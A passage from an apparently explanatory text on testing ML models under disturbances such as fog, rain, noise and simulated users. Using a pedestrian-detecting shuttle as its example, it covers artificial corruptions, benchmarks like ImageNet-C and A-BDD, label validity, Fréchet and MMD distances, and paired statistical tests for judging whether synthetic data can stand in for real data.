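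Some conditions are linked in real use. Guo and colleagues note that road users' behaviour depends on the weather, and people in the rain carry umbrellas and pull up their hoods. To measure how rain alone affects the camera, the makers should film the same person in the same clothes in wet and dry weather. But to estimate how many pedestrians the shuttle will miss on rainy days, they have to include people with umbrellas.

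### Labels for images that people cannot read

If fog hides a pedestrian from the person labelling the image, the pedestrian won't be labelled, and the detector won't be penalised for missing them. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present in dense fog, a labeller marks 80, and the detector finds 72 of those and none of the others. Its score will be 90%, although it found only 72% of the pedestrians. This error can grow as the fog gets denser.

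Sakaridis and colleagues reduced the problem by having people label each ACDC image twice. In the first round, the labellers saw only the disturbed image and left doubtful pixels blank. In the second, they also used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to fill in gaps and correct errors. Pixels whose label changed between the rounds count as unreadable from the disturbed image alone, so testers can score them separately. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total.

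A clear photograph from another day shows where the pavement lies under the snow, but it doesn't show where a pedestrian stood during the snowfall. Later frames of the video may help if the person came closer. For staged scenes, the makers can mark positions on the ground or give the actors a tracking device, so that the labels don't depend on the image. On ordinary journeys, they could use a thermal camera or radar as a second source, though these sensors can miss people too.

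In ImageNet-ES, each photograph takes its label from the picture on the screen, but some photographs are so dark or bright that the object is unrecognisable. Testers have to decide whether misclassifying these counts as a failure. They could leave them out of a general comparison of classifiers. But a shuttle can hit a person who is invisible to its camera, so its makers should keep such cases and report them separately.

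### Keeping test cases independent of the training data

Under ISO's draft, testers should keep the test set's content independent of the training data as far as is practical. In a matched collection, a clear image of a street could end up in the training set and a foggy image of the same street in the test set. The model could then do well by recognising the street. Sakaridis and colleagues prevented this by dividing ACDC geographically, with the same division for all four disturbances. Within each recording, they also chose labelled images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

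The shuttle's makers should hold out whole streets, whole days and at least one camera. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, made this kind of test common in research. In one of the datasets, models classify microscope images from several hospitals by whether they show tumour tissue. A standard model correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% of images from a new hospital.

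Recording on more days also makes the results more precise. If the makers record *m* encounters per day and the results within a day have a correlation of ρ, then *n* encounters contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 500 encounters in heavy rain are worth only about 85 if they come from ten days, but about 263 if they come from fifty. The standard error of the miss rate in heavy rain would then be 3.5 or 2.0 percentage points, rather than the 1.5 calculated earlier. Filming ten people on each of fifty wet days is therefore much better than filming fifty people on each of ten.

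### Known failures and dangerous scenes

Developers often test a new version of a model on cases that the old version got wrong, which favours the new version. Suppose they collect 200 examples of pedestrians that the old detector missed, and the new one finds 140. The old detector's score on this set is zero by construction. A copy of the old detector trained with a different random seed, and no better overall, would also find some of the 200, because equally accurate networks make partly different errors. To compare the versions fairly, developers need new cases chosen without using either detector's results.

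A file of failures also lacks the successes needed to calculate a rate. Thirty misses are alarming if the shuttle met 40 pedestrians in low sun, but much less so if it met 4,000. The file will also omit failures that nobody noticed, such as when the detector missed a pedestrian who stepped aside in time. The makers can still use the file to find new parameters. If low sun appears in it repeatedly, they should record a new set of encounters in low sun, including those the detector handles well.

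Some combinations are too dangerous to stage with people, such as a child running in front of the shuttle on an unlit road in heavy rain. The makers can film part of such a scene safely by leaving the shuttle parked while an actor walks past at a distance, or by pulling a dummy across a closed track. They can check the dummy by comparing how often the detector finds it and real people in safe conditions, for example in daylight at 10, 20 and 30 m. If the rates are equal, the dummy is a more credible substitute in the dangerous scene. The dummy could still fail to represent a wet, running child at night, and the makers cannot safely test that directly.

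## Making disturbed data by processing, simulation and generation

The shuttle's makers can use a computer to produce scenes they can't film, such as a child running across an unlit road in heavy rain. They can add rain to an existing recording, render the scene from a three-dimensional model, or create it with a generative model. These methods also give them exact pairs of images, showing the same scene with and without the disturbance, which are hard to film. But somebody has to specify what fog does to an image, or train a model to imitate it, and any mistake affects the detector's score.

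### Noise, blur and fog in images

The simplest way to imitate sensor noise is to take a finished image and add a random number to every pixel, with the same spread everywhere. The result is an even grain. In a real camera, the noise depends on the light. Light arrives as separate photons, so a pixel that collects *N* of them on average varies by about √*N*, and the electronics add a constant amount of noise, σᵣ. The total standard deviation is

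$$\sigma = \sqrt{N + \sigma_r^2}$$

If σᵣ is 5, the noise in a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a standard deviation of about 100, or 1% of the signal. In a pixel that collects 100 photons from a dark coat at night, the standard deviation is about 11, or 11% of the signal. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to both would match the bright pixel but make the dark one about nine times too noisy. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) therefore imitates low light by first darkening the image and then adding both light-dependent and electronic noise.

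Blur is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$y(i) = \sum_k h(k)\,x(i-k)$$

Here *x* is the sharp image, *y* the blurred one, and *h* a set of weights that add up to 1. Suppose a distant pedestrian is three pixels wide and has brightness 0.2 against a background of 0.8. Averaging over five pixels in a row raises the brightness in the middle of the pedestrian to 0.44, so the contrast there falls from 0.6 to 0.36. A pedestrian ten pixels wide would keep full contrast in the middle.

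When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. A single set of weights for the whole image cannot reproduce this, because it treats everything as equally far away. Kar and colleagues instead use the distance to each pixel to turn the photograph into a cloud of points, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views. These views include places that were hidden in the photograph, such as the pavement behind a pedestrian, so another program has to generate those parts.

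Fog also depends on distance. The standard optical model is

$$I = J\,t + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

*J* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance to the object, and β the density of the fog. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is *t*, and scattered light replaces the rest. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. For 150 m of visibility, β is 0.02 per metre. A coat of brightness 0.2 in front of a wall of 0.6, in fog of 0.8, then looks like this:

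| Distance | *t* | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 40 m | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The method needs the distance to every pixel. Kar and colleagues estimate it with a neural network, so they can add fog to photographs that have no distance data. But if the network estimates that a pedestrian 40 m away is at 20 m, the difference between coat and wall will be 0.27 instead of 0.18, and the pedestrian will be too easy to see. The formula with a single β is also valid only if the fog is equally dense everywhere.

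### Noise and echo in audio

To test a speech recogniser in a noisy place, testers take a clean recording *s* and a recording of noise *n*, and add them as *s* + *gn*. The factor *g* sets the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise in decibels:

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n\,10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}$$

If the speech has an average power of 0.04 and the noise 0.01, the noise signal must be multiplied by *g* = 0.63 to give an SNR of 10 dB. Long pauses in the speech recording can distort this calculation. If half of the recording is silence, its average power is only half that of the spoken words, so the SNR while someone is speaking is 3 dB higher than the stated figure. People also raise their voices in noisy places, and mixing noise into a calm recording does not reproduce this effect.

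Testers can also add echo by convolution. They play a test sound where the speaker would stand, record it at the microphone, and derive the room's response *h*, which lists the strength and delay of each reflection. Convolving a clean recording with *h* makes it sound as if someone had spoken in that room. For example, a reflection that travels 3.4 m further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 samples at 16,000 samples per second. Each response applies to one position of speaker and microphone, so noise from a window needs its own response. If testers mix speech and noise first and then apply the speaker's response to both, the noise will seem to come from the speaker's position.

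In their master's thesis, *Using elementary disturbances for testing of machine learning models*, Hast and Lindevall (2020) tried much cruder operations on images and audio, such as setting random elements of the input to zero. They looked for the disturbance strength at which a model's answer changed, and used the results to predict its accuracy under other disturbances, including audio compressed to 2 kbit/s and overlapping recordings. They concluded that simple disturbances can help with such predictions.

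### Typing errors, paraphrases and templates in text

A program can imitate typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, or replacing one with a letter from an adjacent key. The tester sets the severity by choosing the number of errors per hundred characters. Random errors only approximate real ones, because people make some mistakes far more often than others and correct many of them before sending a message.

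A person or a language model can paraphrase a sentence, and the tested model should give the same answer for both versions. The main risk is that the paraphrase slightly changes the meaning. For example, "the food was good" is stronger praise than "the food was not bad", so a model that rates reviews from one to five stars might be right to score them differently.

CheckList, a method published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, builds test sentences from templates. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 60 negative sentences, such as "I didn't enjoy the flight", from three negations, four verbs and five things. Testers use three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with a known answer, like these 60. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error or replacing a city name.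 A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. For example, adding "The crew was rude" to a review should not make its rating more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't need a correct answer for the original text, so testers can run them on unlabelled messages. The 60 template sentences provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests, because they share one structure and a model that mishandles it may fail all of them.

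### ImageNet-C and its successors

For its time, ImageNet-C was a large step towards comparable tests, because everyone could use the same corruptions at the same severities. To compare a network *f* with AlexNet on corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up each network's error rates *E* over the five severities *s*:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

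Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 45, 50 and 65%, and AlexNet's are 55, 65, 75, 80 and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the sums, 225/365, or 62%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Which network a tester chooses can depend on the score used. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but had a lower mean corruption error (73.4% against 76.7%) and a much lower relative one (92.8% against 105.0%).

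Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because doing so would make them overestimate robustness. They supplied four others to use during development, such as spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens.

Later benchmarks tried to correct particular weaknesses. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduced ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. The 3D Common Corruptions of Kar and colleagues add scene depth. Some of the 20 corruptions blur or fog the image according to distance. Others place new lights in a three-dimensional model of the scene or move the camera until furniture partly hides an object.

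The corruptions in ImageNet-C are also less novel for newer models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the web images used to train these models probably already include blur, noise and compression. They easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of web images. Their benchmark instead uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They set the strongest level so that either people or a current model could only guess. In tests with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. LAION-C is a reasonable test of how a model responds to something new, but we can learn little from it about the shuttle, which will never encounter these distortions on the street.

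The older benchmarks are still used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on making image models more robust, tests on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a 12-corruption version of the depth-aware set.

### Simulated scenes and sensor models

To simulate an image, engineers describe the shapes, materials and lights in a scene. A program calculates the light that reaches the lens, and a sensor model turns this light into pixels, adding lens blur, photon noise and electronic noise and applying the camera's image processing. The scene description includes every pedestrian's position, so the program can label even those completely hidden by fog. The makers could also repeat the scene with the running child under every combination of conditions without endangering anybody.

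*Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that more than half of the autonomous-driving methods published in 2022 and 2023 were trained or tested in simulation. Not every driving simulator can test a camera-based detector. SUMO, for example, simulates traffic across a city and shows it from above. CARLA, an open-source simulator that moved to a newer graphics engine, Unreal Engine 5, in December 2024, can produce realistic camera images and data from other sensors. Better graphics make the streets more realistic, but the makers still have to measure their own camera's noise, exposure and image processing. If they simulate a generic camera instead, the simulated night images may be much cleaner than the ones their shuttle records.

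### Reconstructed scenes and generative editing

Engineers can reconstruct a street from a recorded drive instead of building it by hand. They start with images from known camera positions and adjust a three-dimensional representation until its renderings match the images. In Gaussian splatting, a widely used method, the representation consists of many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Engineers can then move the camera or the pedestrians and render new images of the street. UniSim (2023) did this for both camera and lidar. SplatAD (2025) uses Gaussian splatting for both sensors and models effects such as the rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image at slightly different times.

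Reconstructions are most reliable near the path that the recording vehicle drove. If the camera never recorded the back of a parked van, its appearance in the reconstruction is a guess. Reconstructions also keep the recorded lighting, so a street filmed at noon has noon shadows unless another method separates the colour of each surface from the light falling on it.

Diffusion models can change the weather or the time of day more freely. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can produce a picture from pure noise in many small steps. To edit a recording, engineers add noise to the original image and have the model remove it, guided by a description such as "heavy rain at night". They can also give the model a depth map and the outlines of objects to keep the layout fixed. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer1 (2025) generates video from such controls. The usual failures are local,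 and a distant pedestrian may disappear, change posture or merge with a lamp post.

The strength of a generated disturbance is hard to set. Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024), in *A-BDD*, note that common methods of transferring the style of one image to another produce realistic images but don't let users vary the intensity of the weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, use a generative model that takes an image and a code, which determines how snow or rain appears in the image. They limit how far the code may vary, which lets them control severity, but not in millimetres of rain per hour.

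### Language models as simulated users

Disturbances for a chat assistant can come from users who are vague, impatient or wrong about the facts. To simulate such users, developers give a language model a role, a goal and some private information. For example, the model may play a passenger who wants to change a flight and has lost the booking number. The model then talks to the assistant, and a program checks whether the assistant has changed the right booking. Developers can run the same case with a polite user, an angry one and one who makes many typing errors.

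τ-bench (2024) made this kind of test popular for assistants that can use software tools. Its successor, τ²-bench (2025), also lets the simulated user act, for instance by changing a setting on a phone while the assistant gives instructions. Its designers restrict what the user can do through these tools, partly to keep the simulation from drifting away from the task.

A simulated user who supplies every detail in the first message makes the assistant look better than it is. If the simulated user strays from its goal or gives a made-up booking number, the assistant looks worse, because the conversation then fails through no fault of the assistant. Developers should read a sample of both failed and successful conversations to see how often these problems occur.

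### Applying an effect at the wrong stage

An image passes through several stages before it reaches a detector. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides them into the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's image processing, and data transfer. Fog, for example, belongs to the environment stage, and transmission damage belongs to data transfer. Testers usually have only the finished image, so they often simulate effects from earlier stages by altering that image.

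Suppose the shuttle's makers imitate blur in a noisy night recording by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours. This also averages the noise and reduces its standard deviation to about a third. In a real camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the noise would remain. The processed image therefore has too little noise, and the detector's score will probably be too high. The score may instead be too low if the makers add noise after the camera's own noise reduction, because nothing then removes it.

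The processing stage at which fog is added also matters, because the fog formula describes amounts of light, while cameras store brightness on a curve that gives more room to dark tones. If the values in the fog example were stored values, mixing them directly would leave a difference of 0.18 between coat and wall at 40 m. The correct procedure is to convert the values to light, add the fog and convert them back. With a typical curve, in which light is proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2, this leaves a difference of only 0.10. Mixing the stored values directly therefore leaves almost twice as much contrast as it should, which again makes the detector look more robust than it is.

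### Leaving out effects that occur together

Besides falling in streaks, rain darkens the sky, wets the road and leaves drops on the lens. Assion and colleagues found that an earlier rain program drew every streak separately but left out these other effects. Their own dataset, A-BDD, treats the effects separately and has 35 altered versions of each of 1,820 driving images. Some versions have only streaks and a grey sky, while others have reflections on a wet street, puddles, or several effects combined. If testers add only streaks, a detector that fails because of drops on the lens will pass, and its score in rain will be too high.

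The original image also limits what processing can represent. Summer images with added fog still show people in T-shirts, and may show sharp shadows that real fog would soften. A-BDD uses only daytime images because its programs don't work well enough at night, so it can't show how headlights reflect from a wet road in the dark. It does include low sun with matching shadows, the condition missing from the shuttle's six parameters.

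Errors in data tables are linked in similar ways. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of these columns, they could predict very accurately from the other entries which values were missing. Deleting values at random therefore imitates a kind of gap that is rare in such data. Their program, SAVAGE, searches for damaging patterns, such as wages missing mainly for people without insurance. Altering about 5% of the data in this way did far more harm than random errors. Because SAVAGE looks for the worst plausible pattern, typical linked errors may do less damage.

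### Severity without a physical unit

The same severity number can mean very different things. Becker and colleagues measured how much ImageNet-C's corruptions change an image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared change}}$$

A lower value means a larger change: 20 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, and 10 dB to about 0.32. These are some of their results, in decibels:

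| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Pixelation | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

Fog at its mildest changes the pixels more than pixelation at its strongest, and elastic distortion changes them more at severity 1 than at severity 5. But the size of the change is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be. The strongest brightening changes the pixels far more than the strongest pixelation, yet the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained were about three times as accurate on brightened images as on pixelated ones. Becker and colleagues use such measurements to describe a disturbance, but warn against using them to predict how a model will perform.

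Kar and colleagues set the severity levels of their depth-aware corruptions so that the corrupted images have about the same measured structural similarity to the originals as those in ImageNet-C. This makes the two benchmarks easier to compare, but the levels still have no physical unit.

Because the severity scale has no unit, the shuttle's score can be too high or too low. Suppose the shuttle's makers use "severity 3" to represent visibility of 150 m. If the setting corresponds to 300 m, 67% of the light from a pedestrian 40 m away gets through instead of 45%, and the score is too high. If it corresponds to 30 m, less than 2% gets through, and the score is far too low. The type of disturbance can also change between levels. In A-BDD's wet-street images, only the two highest levels include drops on the lens, so if a detector gets much worse at level 4, the cause may be the drops rather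 than the wetter street.

### Changing the correct answer

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls a disturbance safe if it preserves the correct label, however much it changes the image. Elastic distortion can fail this condition unnoticed, because it moves parts of an image while benchmarks, as Becker and colleagues note, usually leave the labels where they were. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 20 pixels wide and the distortion moves the pedestrian 8 pixels to the side. If a detector marks the new position perfectly, its box overlaps the old one by 12 pixels, out of a combined width of 28. This 43% overlap is below the usual minimum of 50%, so the tester counts a correct detection as both a miss and a false alarm.

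In text, replacing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "I can now recommend it" becomes "I can not recommend it". If the test keeps the original label, a sentiment model that correctly classifies the changed sentence as negative is marked wrong, and its score is too low.

A disturbance can also remove the evidence for an answer. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because it often hides the object. The shuttle's makers should keep pedestrians in the test even when realistic artificial fog hides them, as they do with real fog. But if a diffusion model has deleted a pedestrian while adding rain, keeping the old label makes the score too low. If the makers instead have people relabel the edited images, the score may become too high, because the edits are most likely to delete small and distant pedestrians,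 which are harder to detect.

### Traces of the processing

Processing can change data in ways unrelated to the disturbance. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also contains some compression damage. If testers compare it with an uncompressed original, they will attribute both effects to noise and overestimate how much noise reduces performance. They can avoid this by putting the undisturbed images through the same steps with the disturbance set to zero.

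A model can also learn to use such marks. Suppose the shuttle's makers add artificial fog only to training images with pedestrians, because those are the images they care about. The detector may learn that the texture of this fog means somebody is present, and its score on test images with the same fog will then be too high. The false-alarm rate on foggy images of empty streets would reveal the problem.

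Generated images have their own textures. Siedel and colleagues report that these images still differ visibly from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their value for training. The researchers replaced the textures with those of paintings so that a classifier would learn more from the shapes. In a test set, an unnatural texture can raise or lower the score. A detector may miss a rendered pedestrian because the skin and clothing look like plastic, or find an inserted one easily because of the sharp edge around it.

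### Testing on the disturbances used in training

Developers often train models on processed images to make them more robust. This is legitimate, but testing the models with the same operations gives misleading results. If a detector was trained with the artificial fog described above, its score on that fog will overstate how well it handles fog in general.

Training and test disturbances can overlap even when they have different names, because different operations can produce nearly the same image. Mintun and colleagues measured the distance between each test corruption and the nearest training alteration in a space of visual features. Models tended to perform better when that distance was smaller. Several training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did considerably worse on corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. As a precaution, Siedel and colleagues left out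 the noise types in their test sets when they trained with added noise.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested traffic-sign classifiers on images with added rain and found that training on similar images helped. At the highest severity, a classifier trained only on clear images was correct 57.9% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the best one trained with generated rain. A classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes general-purpose image alterations into training, was correct only 29.7% of the time. The 12-point gain from generated rain is good evidence about rain like that in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the classifier would also cope better with fog or a dirty lens.

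Nobody can list every disturbance in the training data of a model trained on web images. The shuttle's makers can at least keep a record of the alterations they apply themselves. To find out how the detector handles a new disturbance, they should keep one whole family of disturbances, such as fog, out of training. If they need artificial fog for training, they will have to test on real recordings from November.

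## How to test whether processed data can replace real data

The shuttle's makers may get only a few days of real fog each November, but they can add artificial fog to any clear image. Before they rely on artificial fog in a test, they need to check that it leads to the same conclusion as real fog, which requires some recordings of real fog. The conclusion they want to draw determines what they should compare and how closely it must match.

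### Different purposes, different evidence

If the makers only want to choose between two detectors, artificial fog can make both miss twice as many pedestrians as real fog does, as long as the better detector still scores better. If they want to estimate how often a detector will fail, the failure rate in artificial fog has to match the rate in real fog. If they want to find and fix individual failures, the artificial fog has to hide the same people as real fog. Some extra failures do little harm in that case because engineers can inspect each one, but they will miss any failure that the artificial fog doesn't produce.

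An older experiment shows how far these purposes can diverge. Wrenninge and Unger (2018), in *Synscapes*, took two networks trained on real street images from Cityscapes and tested them on three sets of computer-made images. They had rendered one set, Synscapes, by simulating the paths of light in detail. The others came from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and from Synthia, a simpler virtual world. The networks assigned a class to every pixel, and the scores measure the same kind of overlap as those for ACDC:

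| Test images | FRRN, all classes | DeepLab, all classes | FRRN, cars | DeepLab, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (real) | 68.3% | 78.8% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Synscapes | 55.9% | 63.6% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 34.1% | 45.8% | 68.0% | 80.3% |
| Synthia | 18.0% | 23.9% | 27.7% | 51.8% |

DeepLab had the higher overall score on every set, even on Synthia, where both networks scored less than a third as high as on real images. Any of the three sets would have identified the better network, but none would have given a good estimate of its real score. For cars alone, Synscapes reversed the order, although both networks' overall scores on it were the closest to their real ones. Two networks also provide little evidence about rankings, because they have a 50% chance of appearing in the right order by luck, compared with one chance in 120 for five networks.

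Wrenninge and Unger point out that when a detector misses a simulated pedestrian, a tester can't tell whether the detector has a real weakness or the image is unrealistic. Simulators have improved since 2018, but testers still face this ambiguity.

Testers can check whether people still recognise the processed cases and agree with their labels, whether the processed and real collections are statistically alike, whether models get the same scores or rankings on both, and whether a model fails on the same cases in both.

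### Labels and human judgement

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes, even if it is unrealistic. For example, a digitally altered picture of a dog may look odd but still be recognisable as an animal.

Riccio and Tonella examined five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier gives a different answer. The programs count every different answer as an error, which is correct only if the new image keeps the label of the original. To check this, the researchers asked 220 people what the images showed, with two people judging each image. Every house-number image was supposed to show a 5. People recognised a digit in 90% of the images from one program, Sinvad, but only 9% of those recognisable images still showed a 5. The classifier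 may well have been right about the rest. Across the five programs, an average of only 38% of the recognisable house-number images kept their label.

These percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed, which were 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the program. Also, the programs search for images that confuse a classifier, so they probably produce images that no longer fit their labels much more often than a program that adds fog to street images.

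Because checking thousands of images by hand is slow, Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network that has learned to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and rejects any image that it reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. They accepted only 35% of one program's handwritten digits, many of which had grey backgrounds instead of the usual black, while people accepted 81%. A validator trained on the shuttle's summer images might similarly reject a real photograph of November fog. The validators also accepted all 20 of Sinvad's attempts to imitate ordinary photographs, although the two human judges agreed on only ten of these and considered four of the ten invalid.

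Some developers check their data less thoroughly than this. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), by Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, draws on interviews held in 2024 with 19 people who develop generative AI and ten experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. Most of the developers worked with text. They usually validated generated data by reading some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". This can catch obvious errors. For example, one developer who wanted responses that reflected various stereotypes found that they were all about tacos, and traced the problem to a single example in the instructions. But the developers found it hard to apply consistent standards, especially when several people inspected the data, and their companies gave validation a lower priority than producing more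 data. A few ran small studies with experts such as doctors. The interviews show what some developers do but not how common each habit is.

Careful visual inspection can't show how a detector will respond to an image. The detector may give different results for two images of fog that look identical to a person, and an artificial-looking sky may not affect its results.

### Statistical distances between collections

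Testers can also measure how much a processed collection differs from a real one. They first use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, called features. The Fréchet distance then compares the averages and the variation of these features:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_r-\mu_p\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_p-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_p)^{1/2}\right)$$

μ is the mean of the features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary separately and together. The subscripts *r* and *p* stand for real and processed data. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μₚ)² + (σᵣ − σₚ)², where σ is the standard deviation.

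The formula treats the features as if they followed a bell curve. Suppose a feature measures fog density, and half the real images have a value of 0.2 and half a value of 0.4. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.1. If the values for the artificial images follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, their distance from the real images is zero, even though about two thirds of them fall between 0.2 and 0.4, where there are no real values.

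The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not assume a bell curve. It uses a function *k* that measures how similar the features of two images are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

In this formula, *x* and *x*′ are randomly chosen real images, *y* and *y*′ are randomly chosen processed ones, and *E* is an average. If both collections come from the same distribution, a real image is on average as similar to a processed one as to another real one, and the result is zero.

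Assion and colleagues calculated both measures for A-BDD, their collection of driving images with artificial weather. They had only 43 real fog images from BDD100K, too few for the Fréchet distance. For rain, one of their artificial versions had a Fréchet distance of 62.0 from the real rain images in BDD100K, compared with 73.6 for unaltered clear images and 60.5 for real rain images from the same dataset. The artificial rain therefore closed most of the gap between clear images and real rain, although the comparison is rough because the distance also depends on the number of images.

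The result also depends on which real rain images the tester uses for comparison. Averaged over all 35 altered versions, the distance was 74 from rain in BDD100K but 129 from rain in ACDC. Assion and colleagues made A-BDD from BDD100K images, so the two share cameras and streets, and some of their similarity is unrelated to weather. The two measures can also rank images in opposite orders. By Fréchet distance, artificial fog from an open-source program was nearly twice as far from ACDC's rain as ordinary BDD100K images were (234.7 against 124.1), but by a version of MMD it was slightly closer (4.2 against 4.5).

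Both measures compare the overall mixture of features, not individual scenes, so they could be close to zero even if the artificial fog hid the wrong pedestrians.

### The three-part argument for A-BDD

Assion and colleagues suggest supporting synthetic data with evidence that it looks right to people, that algorithms respond to it much as they do to real data, and that training on it improves performance on real data. For visual appearance, they show examples rather than run a user study.

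To test further how algorithms respond, they trained a classifier on 4,310 web photographs of fog, rain, snow and sun. It labelled over 91% of their denser artificial fog images as fog, but it labelled the stronger levels of their artificial rain images as fog just as often. It labelled only about 10% of the mildest rain images as rain. The rain images also contain some fog, so the classifier isn't simply wrong, but a tester who used them to measure performance in rain might largely be measuring performance in fog.

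For the training evidence, Assion and colleagues started with a network that scored 50.7% on real rain images from ACDC. Further training on images with artificial rain streaks raised this to 52.1%. But training on artificial fog and sun from the open-source program also raised the score, to 51.3% and 51.1%, so an improvement does not show that the training images looked like rain. The gains may also be exaggerated, because they chose the best of 30 rounds of training by its score on ACDC's rain images.

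Data can also be useful for training but misleading in a test. Training on unrealistically thick fog might help a detector recognise faint outlines, but testing on it could greatly overestimate how often the detector will fail on the street. Three successful results of this kind would therefore make A-BDD more credible, but would not establish that a detector fails as often in A-BDD's artificial rain as in real rain. To establish that, testers have to compare the detector's failures in both.

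### The paired test

Suppose the shuttle's makers place a camera at the roadside on a foggy day, measure the visibility, and photograph an actor standing on a marked spot. After the fog has lifted, they photograph the actor on the same spot in similar light and add artificial fog of the measured density to the clear image. They do this for 200 scenes and run the detector on both foggy versions of each:

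| | Missed in artificial fog | Found in artificial fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in real fog | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Found in real fog | 4 | 179 | 183 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The detector misses 8.5% of the actors in real fog and 6.0% in artificial fog. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this difference. It uses only the 13 scenes in which the two results differ. If the two failure rates were really equal, each of these scenes would be as likely to be a miss in real fog only as a miss in artificial fog only. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to four would then be

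$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.27$$

The p-value is far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the artificial fog is a valid substitute, because the data are compatible with a failure rate five percentage points higher in real fog as well as with equal failure rates.

This mistake is especially easy to make with a small test. With 40 pairs, the detector might miss five actors only in real fog and none only in artificial fog. The failure rates would differ by 12.5 percentage points, yet *p* would be 0.06. McNemar's test can't give a *p*-value below 0.05 unless the results differ in at least six pairs. A tester who treats "no significant difference" as success could therefore accept artificial fog as a replacement only because the test had too little data.

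An equivalence test requires the tester to show that the difference is small. The makers first choose a margin, here two percentage points. Then they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of actors missed only in real fog and only in artificial fog, and *n* is the number of pairs:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

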